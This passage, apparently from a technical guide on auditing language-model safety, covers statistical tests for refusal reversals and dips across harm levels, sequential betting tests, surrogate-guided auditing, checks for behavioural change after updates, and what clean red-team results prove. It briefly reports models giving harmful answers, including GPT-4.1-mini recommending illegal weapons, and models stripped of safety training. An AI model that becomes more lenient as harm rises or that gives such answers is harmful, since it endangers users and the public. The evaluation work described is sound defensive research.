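queries. The Θ means that some tester needs at most a constant multiple of d log n / ε, and that no tester can succeed with fewer than some smaller constant multiple of it. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2012), in *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids*, gave a tester that achieves this rate. The matching lower bound comes from Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2013), in *An optimal lower bound for monotonicity testing over hypergrids*, and it holds even for adaptive testers and for testers that sometimes reject monotone scores.

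The factor 1/ε reflects how rare the faults may be. The factor log n is needed because a fault can occur at any distance along an attribute, as on a single scale, and the factor d because a fault may affect only one attribute. A grid has n^d requests, and the logarithm of n^d is d log n, so testing a 30 by 30 grid takes about as many queries as testing a single scale of 900 requests, apart from the constants.

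The 2012 tester picks random pairs of requests that differ in only one attribute, by a power of two steps (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), and compares their scores. It can skip pairs that differ in both attributes because any reversal between them implies another in a pair that differs in only one. Suppose the score is 70 at harm 3 and detail 2, but 50 at harm 8 and detail 6. If the request at harm 8 and detail 2 scores below 70, it forms a reversal with the first request; otherwise, it forms one with the second.

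Chakrabarty and Seshadhri prove that at least a fraction

ε / (4d(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1))

of the pairs the tester can pick are reversed. For a 30 by 30 grid and ε = 0.1, this is one pair in 480. The auditor would need about 1,440 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding a reversal, although the grid has only 900 requests.

Random sampling needs fewer queries on a grid of this size. The auditor samples about 230 requests at random and compares every comparable pair among them. As on a line, scores at distance ε contain many reversed pairs that share no request. Here there are at least 45, and the sample includes both members of at least one of them 95% of the time. Going by these guarantees, the power-of-two tester needs fewer queries only when the grid is larger than about 700 by 700.

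### Dips and other patterns

A reversal involves only two requests, but an auditor may want to describe a failure that involves more. An *order pattern* describes the relative order of scores at several points on a scale. Ben-Eliezer and Canonne (2017), in *Improved Bounds for Testing Forbidden Order Patterns*, define a sequence as containing a pattern if some of its entries, not necessarily adjacent, have the same relative order from left to right as the pattern's numbers.

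In this notation, a reversal is (2,1), a higher score followed by a lower one. A steady decline is (3,2,1). The pattern (3,1,2) is a dip with a partial recovery. For example, a model might score 80 on a mild request, 30 on a moderately harmful one and 60 on a grave one. GPT-5.5's refusal rates in RefusalBench fall slightly at the borderline tier and are highest at the dual-use tier, which is the pattern (2,1,3), a dip with a full recovery.

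Every dip contains a reversal. In the first example, the drops from 80 to 30 and from 80 to 60 are both reversals. Monotone scores therefore contain no dips, and scores close to monotone are at least as close to having no dips. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model ever becomes more lenient as harm rises does not need to test for longer patterns.

The shape matters if it would change what the developer should do. A dip might mean that safety training covered trivial and extreme requests but not enough of those in between, so adding examples from the middle would help. A steady decline would suggest a more general fault, perhaps in the wording of the requests or in the harm scale. A test for reversals cannot distinguish a dip from a steady decline, but a test for (3,1,2) can, because a steadily falling sequence contains no dip.

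For patterns, ε is the smallest fraction of scores that would have to change to remove every copy of the pattern. As with reversals, an auditor who finds a dip can publish the requests that form it.

### Testing for dips on a line and on a grid

A 2025 paper by Chandramouleeswaran and colleagues is the first systematic study of testing for patterns of three on a grid. The table compares how the number of queries grows with n in their results and in earlier ones for a line, when ε is fixed. Here n is the length of the line or of the grid's side, "polylog n" means some fixed power of log n, and o(1) is an amount that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

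| Pattern | Line, non-adaptive | Line, adaptive | n by n grid, non-adaptive | n by n grid, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal (2,1) | log n | log n | log n | log n |
| Steady decline (3,2,1) | log n | log n | At most polylog n | At most polylog n |
| Dip (3,1,2) | √n | At most polylog n | Between n and n^(4/3) | Between √n and n^(4/5+o(1)) |

Chandramouleeswaran and colleagues prove their lower bounds for the pattern (1,3,2), a rise followed by a partial fall. Negating every score turns this pattern into (3,1,2), so the same bounds apply to dips. The bounds hold only for testers with one-sided error and for small distances, up to about 0.05 for adaptive testers and 0.01 for non-adaptive ones.

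An n by n grid has n² requests, so it is fairer to compare it with a line of n² requests than with a line of n. Testing such a line for dips non-adaptively also takes on the order of n queries. The difference is clearest for adaptive testers, which need only polylog n queries on the line but at least on the order of √n on the grid.

A polylogarithmic number of queries can still be very large. Zhang (2020), in *Improved Algorithm for Permutation Testing*, reduced the number of queries needed to test a line adaptively for (1,3,2) from the order of log²⁶ n / ε⁷ to the order of log⁴ n / ε². If the hidden constant is 1, the logarithm is base 2 and ε = 0.1, the improved bound for 1,000 requests is almost a million queries. Under the same assumptions, the bound is lower than the number of requests only when the scale has more than about 40 million requests.

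### Why adaptive queries help

Adaptive queries reduce the growth rate for dips but not for reversals, because the first part of a dip can show the auditor what to look for next.

Suppose the scores of the 600 mildest requests on a scale run 3, 1, 7, 5, 11, 9 and so on, in 300 neighbouring pairs. The scores of the 300 gravest requests fall from 1,198 to 2 in steps of 4. Each neighbouring pair forms a dip with the one grave request whose score lies between the pair's two scores, such as 3, 1, 2 or 7, 5, 6, and there are no other dips. The auditor knows this general layout but not the exact scores.

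An adaptive auditor queries one pair, sees scores of 7 and 5, and knows that a grave request scoring 6 would complete a dip. Since the scores of the grave requests fall steadily, a binary search finds this request in at most nine more queries, for a total of 11. A non-adaptive auditor has to choose pairs and grave requests at random, and needs a little over 80 queries for a 95% chance that some of them match. As the scale gets longer, the adaptive auditor's query count grows with log n and the non-adaptive auditor's grows with √n.

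Auditors who send their queries in a few batches fall between those who send them all at once and those who choose each query after seeing the previous answer. Ben-Eliezer and Canonne proved that allowing more batches reduces the number of queries needed for the pattern (1,3,2) on a line.

Binary search is less effective on a grid because many requests are incomparable. No request outranks another on a diagonal where each step up in harm comes with a step down in detail, so their scores can be in any order without creating a reversal. Chandramouleeswaran and colleagues construct cases in which two such diagonals contain the same values in different random orders, and finding a pattern requires locating the same value on both.

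Even an auditor who knows which two diagonals to search has no order to guide them. The best option is to sample both until a match appears, like waiting for two people in a group to share a birthday. With about n requests on each diagonal, this takes on the order of √n queries. Non-adaptive auditors face harder cases, in which the match could be almost anywhere among about n² requests, so they need on the order of n queries.

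The adaptive tester that uses n^(4/5+o(1)) queries divides the grid into blocks and the scores into ranges. It samples each block to see which ranges of scores are common there, then searches the most promising combinations of blocks for a complete pattern. Nobody yet knows whether a better tester could get closer to √n.

### Why patterns of four are harder

On a line, if many scores would have to change to remove every copy of a pattern, there are always many copies that share no requests with each other. The known testers for longer patterns rely on this because it gives them many separate chances to find a copy.

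This can fail on a grid for patterns of four. Chandramouleeswaran and colleagues give an example for (2,4,1,3), a pattern in which refusals would rise, drop to their lowest point and partly recover. One row contains, in order, 2s, a single 4, 1s and 3s. The column that crosses this row at the 4 contains 5s, 7s, the same 4 and then 6s. Both the row and the column contain many copies of the pattern, and all of them use the shared 4.

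Deleting that request would remove every copy, but changing its score cannot, because the score would have to be 3 or less to remove the copies in the row and 5 or more to remove those in the column. Removing every copy therefore takes on the order of n changes, even though no two copies are separate. A tester that relies on there being many separate copies is not guaranteed to find one here.

This shows only that the usual argument fails for (2,4,1,3), not that testing for it takes many queries. Chandramouleeswaran and colleagues show that deleting and changing scores give the same distance whenever a pattern begins or ends with its lowest or highest number, so the problem does not affect 20 of the 24 patterns of four. For these, random sampling works with on the order of n^(3/2) queries, fewer than the n² requests on the grid but far more than polylog n.

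### Refuse-or-answer labels and short rating scales

The lower bounds for numerical scores depend on having many possible scores. For reversals on grids, Belovs proved a version that accounts for r, the number of possible scores. When r is small, his bound grows roughly with log r instead of d log n. For ratings from 1 to 5, the bound is so weak that tests using far fewer queries might exist.

Such tests do exist for refuse-or-answer labels. *A o(d) · polylog n Monotonicity Tester for Boolean Functions* (Black, Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, 2017) reports that the best earlier testers for reversals in two-valued labels needed a number of queries proportional to d, however many steps each attribute had. *A d^(1/2+o(1)) Monotonicity Tester for Boolean Functions on d-Dimensional Hypergrids* (Black, Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, 2023) reduced the growth to roughly √d, still independent of n. The improvement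 matters little for an audit of two or three attributes, but because the number of queries does not depend on n, dividing harm into finer steps does not require more of them.

The pattern (3,1,2) needs three different scores, so it cannot occur when the only labels are "refused" and "answered". The corresponding dip with these labels is a refusal, then an answer, then another refusal as harm rises.

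*Testing of matrix-poset properties* (Fischer and Newman, 2007) gives a tester with one-sided error for any finite list of forbidden patterns in two-valued labels on a grid. The number of queries is polynomial in 1/ε and does not depend on n, so the √n lower bound for dips in numerical scores does not apply to these labels. The paper also gives a less efficient tester for labels with any fixed number of possible values, such as ratings from 1 to 5. But Chandramouleeswaran and colleagues note that the number of queries, though independent of n, can be doubly exponential in d and 1/ε in some cases.

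### What this means for a 30 by 30 grid

For n = 30, √n is about 5, n^(4/5) is about 15 and n^(4/3) is about 93. But the bounds omit constants and powers of log n, which matter more than n itself on a grid this small. An auditor therefore can't conclude from them that 15 adaptive queries are enough to test a 30 by 30 grid for dips.

Both the lower and upper bounds are of little use at this size. For a 27 by 27 grid, Chandramouleeswaran and colleagues' lower-bound proof only rules out adaptive testers that use three queries or fewer, and a tester needs three just to see a dip. For the upper bound, one step of their tester samples m log⁴ n requests to divide the scores into about m ranges. With logarithms to base 2 and m = 2, this is about 1,160 samples, more than the 900 requests on the grid.

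Random sampling gives more useful figures if each request has a fixed score. If at least 10% of the scores would have to change to remove every dip, the grid contains at least 30 dips, no two of which share a request. About 410 random requests include all three members of at least one of these dips 95% of the time. With 300 requests, the chance is at least about 67%. For reversals, when the same share of scores would have to change, 230 requests were enough for 95%.

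None of these figures apply to a chatbot whose answers vary between runs. The auditor should then pool the requests, as on a single scale, but into a much coarser grid. With two levels of harm and two of detail, 300 queries allow 75 per cell. If refusal rates are near one half, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 25 points between neighbouring cells, after a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons. With three levels of each attribute, there are 33 queries per cell and 12 comparisons, so the detectable drop rises to about 43 points.

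Confirming a dip also takes more evidence than confirming a reversal. Suppose an auditor sends 100 requests at each of three harm levels, and the true refusal rates are 70% for mild, 40% for moderate and 55% for grave requests. A one-sided test at the 5% level would almost certainly detect the drop from mild to moderate. To confirm the full (3,1,2) pattern, the auditor must also show that the grave rate is below the mild rate and above the moderate one. Each of these gaps is only 15 points, and the chance of confirming both is about 44%.

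## Choosing queries as results come in and stopping early

The statistical tests described so far require the auditor to fix the number of queries in advance. If a model has an obvious reversal, the auditor may have enough evidence after 50 of 300 queries and still have to send the rest. An adaptive design would avoid these unnecessary queries, but it needs a different kind of test.

### Why repeated checks inflate false alarms

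The matched-pair test counts only the pairs in which the model refuses exactly one of the two requests. After 30 such pairs, the auditor would report a reversal at the 5% level if the model refused the mild request in at least 20 of them. If the model treats both levels equally, this happens 4.9% of the time.

Now suppose the auditor recalculates the p-value after every pair and stops as soon as it is 5% or lower. Five reversed pairs at the start are enough, because the chance of that is 1 in 32, or 3.1%. Later stopping points include seven of the first eight and nine of the first eleven. Each check has a low false alarm rate, but the auditor makes many checks, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 pairs is about 13%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook by Ramdas and Wang, calls this practice "peeking".

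### Evidence as winnings

An e-process avoids the problem by measuring evidence as winnings in a betting game. In the game described in *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026), the auditor starts with an imaginary 1 dollar and bets against a hypothesis, such as "this model has no reversals". Before each observation, they choose a bet that would not make money on average if the hypothesis were true. Their wealth carries over to the next round and can never fall below zero. Large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis because they would be unlikely if it were true.

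The auditor can stop at any time, because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average. If the hypothesis is true, their expected wealth when they stop is therefore at most 1 dollar. An *e-process* is any running total that is never negative and whose expected value when the auditor stops is at most 1 under the hypothesis, whatever the stopping rule.

Suppose the auditor stops as soon as their wealth reaches 20 dollars. If a model without reversals had more than a 5% chance of letting them reach 20, those cases alone would raise their expected wealth above 0.05 × 20 = 1 dollar, which is impossible. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. More generally, a threshold of 1/α dollars keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. This result is called *Ville's inequality*, and it holds even if the number of queries is unlimited.

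### A betting test for reversals

To test for reversals, the auditor sends pairs of requests, one mild and one grave, and ignores any pair where the model refuses both or answers both. The auditor multiplies their wealth by 1.5 if the model refuses only the mild request, and by 0.5 if it refuses only the grave one. If the wealth starts at 1, it reaches 17.1 after seven reversed pairs in a row and 25.6 after an eighth, which passes the threshold of 20.

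These bets don't make money on average if the model has no reversals. Let p be the probability that the model refuses the mild request and r the probability that it refuses the grave one. If the two answers are independent, the model refuses only the mild request with probability p(1 − r) and only the grave one with probability r(1 − p). The first minus the second is p − r, which is zero or negative if there is no reversal. So when the answers differ, they are reversed at most half the time, and the average multiplier is at most (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.

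An auditor who can stop the test at any time needs more evidence to reach a positive result. In the earlier example of 100 matched pairs, 21 of the 30 disagreeing pairs were reversed, for a p-value of 0.021. The wealth after those 30 pairs would be 1.5²¹ × 0.5⁹, or about 9.7, less than half of what the auditor needs. With 22 reversed pairs it would be 29. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the 1/α threshold is stricter than necessary when the number of observations is limited. Over 30 disagreeing pairs, the betting test has a false alarm rate of about 3%, compared with 13% for repeated p-values.

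### Why the auditor may pick the pairs

Suppose the first few reversed pairs are all about poisons, so the auditor sends more pairs about poisons. This would invalidate an ordinary p-value, but not the betting test. If the model has no reversals, the next pair, if it disagrees, has at most a 50% chance of being reversed, regardless of its subject or the earlier results. The expected multiplier is therefore at most 1, so no choice of pairs can raise the false alarm rate, though a bad choice wastes queries.

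The auditor must choose each pair and the size of the bet before seeing the answers, and must count every disagreeing pair. They can't send 100 pairs and then bet only on those that look promising. They can send the same pair again, since a new run is a new observation, but not if the provider returns a stored copy of the earlier answer. One chance reversal repeated eight times would then be enough to win. The test also doesn't correct for a judge that misses more refusals at the grave level, because those errors would make the auditor's bets profitable even if the model had no reversals.

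When the auditor picks the pairs, a win shows that at least one of them has a reversal, but not that the model refuses grave requests less often on average. To test the averages, the auditor has to draw pairs at random from the two harm levels. The difference in frequency between the two kinds of disagreement then equals the difference between the average refusal rates, so the same bets work.

An auditor testing several subjects can play a separate game for each. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) notes that earlier sequential tests of language models used a Bonferroni correction for this and discusses ways of merging the tests instead. The simplest is to average the wealth across the games, which is valid because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. With four subjects and wealths of 40, 30, 10 and 2, the average is 20.5, so the auditor can conclude that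 at least one subject has a reversal. A Bonferroni correction would require a wealth of 80 in a single game.

### How much to bet

Multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 work well for severe reversals but badly for moderate ones. With them, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average only if more than 63% of disagreeing pairs are reversed. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 lower this to 55%, but the auditor would then need 17 reversed pairs in a row to win, rather than eight.

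In the earlier example, the model refuses 60% of mild requests and 45% of grave ones. If the auditor pairs requests at random, about half the pairs disagree and 65% of those are reversed. Reaching 20 would take roughly 700 queries on average with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, but about 280 with 1.3 and 0.7, which are close to optimal for this gap.

With a budget of 300 queries, the better bets detect this reversal about two-thirds of the time, using about 210 queries on average. A fixed test that uses all 300 detects it 83% of the time. Betting therefore saves queries but has less power when the reversal is about as large as the auditor planned for. Betting is more useful when the reversal is larger. With refusal rates of 80% and 30%, the same bets would end the audit after about 50 queries.

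*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different kind of audit, which checks whether a gateway that passes queries to language models is using the model its customers asked for. When the gateway sent 30% of queries to a model of a different size from the same family, a betting test stopped after about 28 queries on average. For a different model altogether, it took about 68. The test detected both substitutions more than 99% of the time. In a harder case, where the temperature was changed, it detected the change less than 1% of the time and nearly always used all 200 queries.

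Betting also lets the auditor continue an inconclusive audit. If their wealth is 12 after 300 queries and they find money for another 100, they can carry on from 12. But the observed gap when the audit stops is usually too large, because a lucky run of reversals ends the audit early. The auditor therefore still needs a fresh random sample to measure the true gap.

### Testing the model and the auditor at once

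If the auditor's wealth never reaches 20, the model may be sound, or the auditor may have chosen queries that missed its faults. Zhou and colleagues address this ambiguity by playing two betting games against two hypotheses.

- The *model's null* states that the system's average score is at or above a chosen threshold on every group that makes up at least a given share of inputs. Winning against it means the auditor has found a failure.
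- The *auditor's null* states that the auditor's search will have settled on a failing group by observation m and will stay on failing groups from then on. Winning against it means the system has passed this audit.

The auditor chooses the search budget m in advance. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, because a search can settle on a failing group only if one exists. The auditor can therefore use a threshold of 20 in both games and keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. If neither game reaches 20, the audit is inconclusive.

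A system can fail at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that it cannot meaningfully pass before observation m. Two audits can look identical up to observation m − 1, even if the search in the first finds a failing group at observation m and stays there, while the search in the second never finds one. No rule can tell them apart before m, so a rule that passed the second system early more than 5% of the time would also pass the first, a false alarm, more than 5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore start the second game only at observation m.

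Whether a system passes depends as much on the search as on the system. Zhou and colleagues show that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows without limit, if the search is certain to end up on a failing group whenever one exists. With a few hundred queries, a weak search can miss the failing groups and let a faulty system pass.

In the first game, the simplest bet compares two guesses about a group's accuracy. If the threshold is 85% and the auditor guesses that the group's accuracy is 75%, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.25/0.15, or 1.67, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.75/0.85, or 0.88. Six wrong answers in a row would be enough to win. Zhou and colleagues also tried updating the guess after each answer and spreading the initial stake over many possible starting points.

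Spreading the stake helps when the auditor needs time to find the fault. In the test for reversals with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, an auditor who lost the first six bets while exploring would then need 18 reversed pairs in a row to win. If they had decided beforehand to hold back half the stake until the seventh disagreeing pair, they would need only 10.

### What the experiments showed

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated answers to the 448 questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They gave each kind of question a probability of a correct answer and drew the results at random, without using a language model. The accuracy threshold was 85%. In the main version, the sound system scored 92 to 96% on chemistry, and three faulty ones scored 60 to 77%, 50 to 75% and 25 to 40%. Accuracy in biology and physics never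 fell below the threshold.

The adaptive auditor had no information about which subject was faulty. After each answer, it retrained a small set of neural networks to predict accuracy from the text of a question, then usually chose a question with low predicted accuracy. Zhou and colleagues repeated each simulation 100 times, with a search budget m of 40 and a limit of 250 observations.

Adaptive auditors detected the faults much more often than auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance. Auditors did best when they updated the guess and spread the stake. Those with fixed plans often passed faulty systems, and Zhou and colleagues warn that these passes could be mistaken for evidence of robustness. When there was no fault, the methods controlled false alarms, although better searches took longer to pass a sound system. Setting m to 10 or 70 gave similar results.

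An auditor who already knew where the fault was could detect it after as few as 15 to 25 observations. This is the best case, since a real auditor has to find the fault first. The faults were also fairly easy to find, because chemistry makes up 42% of the questions. In the most severe case, the system's accuracy over the whole set was at most 75%, so even a random sample could have shown that something was wrong.

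The second experiment used a real system in which a language model extracts information about patients' housing, substance use, safety and other social needs from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The model's labels matched theirs 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. With a threshold of 83%, 11 of the 28 categories failed.

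The adaptive auditor started with 20 random comparisons and could use up to 400, with m again set to 40. Over 40 repetitions, it learned to concentrate on the weak categories, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it. Except for an auditor that knew some of the weak categories in advance, the same betting method as before had the most power and needed the fewest observations.

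Both experiments compared a group's accuracy with a fixed threshold, and neither tested refusals or whether scores were in the right order. Testing for a reversal means comparing two groups whose refusal rates are both unknown. The query counts from these experiments do not carry over to the test for reversals described above, but the guarantee against false alarms does, because it depends only on the bets being fair.

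### Using a surrogate model to choose queries

A *surrogate* is a small model that the auditor trains to imitate the audited system. Hartmann and colleagues use surrogates in their adaptive method, Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA). BAFA estimates the difference in *AUC* between two social groups. AUC is the probability that a system scores a random positive example, such as a toxic comment, above a random negative one.

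1. Query a few examples from each group and record the system's scores.
2. Train two surrogates to match all the recorded scores to within 0.01. Push one towards the largest possible gap between the groups, and the other towards the smallest.
3. Treat the gaps of the two surrogates as the upper and lower bounds on the true gap, and their midpoint as the estimate.
4. Query the 16 examples on which the two surrogates disagree most, and repeat from step 2.

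If both surrogates fit everything the auditor has seen but disagree about a comment, the system's score for that comment will rule out at least one of them. In Hartmann and colleagues' hate-speech audit, though, most of the saving in queries came from the bounds. Stratified sampling took 5,956 queries on its own and 457 with the bounds, while the full method, which also chooses examples by disagreement, took 144.

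Hartmann and colleagues summarise the saving as about tenfold, a rough average of very different results. The saving over stratified sampling was 41-fold on the hate-speech classifier and about fivefold on GPT-4.1-mini, but only 1.4-fold on GPT-4.1-mini at the looser tolerance. BAFA was also less accurate than stratified sampling at first on GPT-4.1-mini, with an average error of 0.098 after 100 queries, compared with 0.058. By 250 queries it was more accurate, with an average error of 0.022 compared with 0.043.

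The bounds are reliable only if the surrogate can imitate the system well. On the hate-speech classifier, a relative of the BERT model that served as surrogate, the true gap lay within the bounds in at least 95% of rounds. On GPT-4.1-mini, it lay within them in only 33 to 37%. The bounds missed by about 0.01 on average, which is large relative to the true gap of 0.02 to 0.045. Hartmann and colleagues attribute these misses to the mismatch between surrogate and system. This is plausible, but the two audits also differed in their task and in the size of the gap.

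Hartmann and colleagues knew the true gap, so they could count queries until the average error fell below the tolerance. A real auditor sees only the bounds and, because these are often wrong, might not know when to stop. The method also takes hours on a powerful graphics card, with 17 to 40 seconds of processing per query.

BAFA would be hard to apply to a chatbot's refusals. It requires the surrogate to match every recorded score closely, but a single refusal is weak evidence of how often the model refuses a request if the true rate is 60%. BAFA would work better on a moderation filter that returns a stable score. For a chatbot, the auditor could use a surrogate only to choose pairs and apply the betting test to the answers, much as Zhou and colleagues' adaptive auditor does. A poor surrogate would then waste queries without causing false alarms.

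### Rechecking a model after an update

After an update, an auditor may want to know whether an earlier result still holds without repeating the whole audit. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, propose a betting test for this. The auditor sends each prompt to the old and the new version and scores both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier answers, turns each score s into a number φ(s) between −0.5 and 0.5, trying to make these numbers higher for the old version than for the new one. The auditor then multiplies their wealth by

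(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^t,

where t is the amount of change they are willing to tolerate. If t is 0 and the two versions have the same distribution of scores, the differences average out to zero and the bet is fair. If the distributions differ by at most t, the top of the fraction averages at most 1 + t, which is never more than e^t, so the auditor still cannot expect to make money.

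Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, saving ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when they compared a model with itself. In a separate test of translation quality, 100 prompts were nearly always enough to tell Llama 3 from a much better translator.

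Their results also show why rechecking is worthwhile. When they trained Llama 3 further on ordinary tasks, its toxicity rose. One version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

For a harm audit, however, the test can miss the change that matters most. If an update swapped the refusal rates for mild and grave requests, the overall rate on an equal mix would stay the same, and the test would not detect the swap. The auditor can avoid this by testing each harm level separately. Richter and colleagues add that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as *backdoors*, where a model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger. The test also detects improvements as readily as faults, so an alarm is a reason to repeat the audit but doesn't show that the new version is worse.

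Each prompt needs two queries, one for each version, so a test with several hundred prompts would exceed a budget of 300. The auditor can halve the number of queries in the recheck by saving the old version's answers before the update. This also keeps the comparison possible if the developer withdraws the old version.

### Choosing a method

| Method | When it pays off | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
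| Fixed test | The auditor knows what size of gap matters and can afford the full sample | Checking early inflates false alarms |
| Betting on pairs | The reversal may be large, or the auditor wants to follow up leads | Bets that are too large or too small miss moderate reversals |
| Zhou and colleagues' two games | The auditor has a required minimum score and a good way of searching | A weak search passes a faulty system |
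| BAFA | The system returns stable scores and queries cost more than computing | The bounds miss the true gap if the surrogate is a poor match |
| Behavioural-shift test | The auditor has already tested an earlier version | Opposite changes at different harm levels cancel out |

The betting test can also use leads from methods that were not designed as statistical tests. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) searches for categories of ordinary queries that lead a model to break a stated principle. In one case, GPT-4.1-mini recommended illegal weapons when users asked for lists of prison survival tools. The scores of these hand-picked categories don't measure how often the model fails. But an auditor could take a category found this way, write mild and serious requests within it, and start betting on new answers with a wealth of 1.

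## What a result without failures shows

An auditor may use all 300 queries without finding a failure, such as an answer that gives usable help with a seriously harmful request. This result puts an upper limit on the model's likely failure rate, but it doesn't show that the model never fails.

### The rule of three

If the model fails on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent queries is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, the auditor sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

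p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n queries produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it is best known from a 1983 JAMA article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. With 300 queries the bound is 0.99%. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3, and the bound for 300 queries rises to 1.5%.

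The bound covers only the population the auditor randomly sampled the requests from. If the 300 requests came from a list of 5,000 questions about poisons, the bound covers that list, for the model version and settings tested. It doesn't cover questions about explosives, or the questions that real poisoners ask. If the auditor picked the 300 by hand, they are not a random sample, and the bound doesn't cover any wider population.

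*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so attackers' prompts might resemble the test sets more closely. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts that could settle this.

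The bound also depends on what the auditor counts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33 to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw such an answer. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

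The bound rises if the judge misses failures or the requests are related, and both problems are common. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. In an audit, a judge who recognises only 80% of failures raises the bound from 1% to about 1.25%. If the 300 requests are ten wordings each of 30 questions, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 158 independent requests, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%.

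### How much a clean result should change the odds

Kaur's paper is a preprint by a single author, but its main results follow from a few lines of algebra that anyone can check. It compares two hypotheses: that the model's harm rate is p, or that it is only half of p, the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is the chance of that result under the higher rate divided by its chance under the lower one:

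Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Multiplying the odds of the higher rate by the ratio Λ₀ gives the new odds. A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The table lists Kaur's calculations of how many independent prompts, all without a failure, are needed to meet each of three standards of evidence.

| Standard | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
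| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Give a model with this harm rate less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Divide the odds of the higher rate by ten | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

The middle standard is the rule of three in reverse. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, meets all three standards at a harm rate of 1% and none at 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce 520 clean answers 59% of the time. The likelihood ratio at that rate is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%.

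Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given budget. With 300 queries and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result divides the odds by at most 4.5, lowering the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 18%. Rescoring the same answers cannot raise this ceiling. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

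These figures depend on the second hypothesis. If the alternative to a 1% harm rate were a model that never fails, halving the odds would take 69 clean prompts instead of 138. An auditor who reports a likelihood ratio should therefore state both rates.

### One failure against a clean sheet

If the auditor finds exactly one failure in n prompts, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n − 1).

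The factor of 2 appears because a failure is twice as likely under the higher rate. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 0.1%, Λ₁ is 1.54, so one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. No failures divides those odds by 1.30, which is weaker evidence. The two results are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 0.69/n, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.23% for 300.

Above that rate, Kaur finds that a run with no failures is stronger evidence than a run with one, by a factor of 1.4 at a harm rate of 1%. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour a lower rate. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times. One failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it divides the odds of the higher rate by 6.8. A run with no failures divides them by 13.7. The factor of 1.4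 is the ratio of the logarithms of these two numbers.

The comparison also only concerns how often the model fails. A test without failures is very weak evidence that the model can't give dangerous instructions at all, whereas one confirmed failure is enough to show that it can.

### Why attack success is the wrong measure

An auditor who sends cleverly written attacks instead of a fixed list may expect a clean result to be worth more. That depends on how the attacks would have worked on other models. Let q₁ be the probability that an attack succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If n independent attacks all fail, the likelihood ratio is

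[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

Suppose an attack succeeds on an unsafe model with probability q₁ = 0.9 and on a safe one with probability q₀ = 0.1. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary test set with a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean prompts for the same reduction. If q₀ is also 0.9, perhaps because the judge counts harmless generalities as a success, failure is equally likely with either model, so it provides no evidence. With q₀ = 0.85, five failed attacks provide less evidence than one failure of the first attack. Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the formula, but they show why a high success rate does not by itself make an attack informative.

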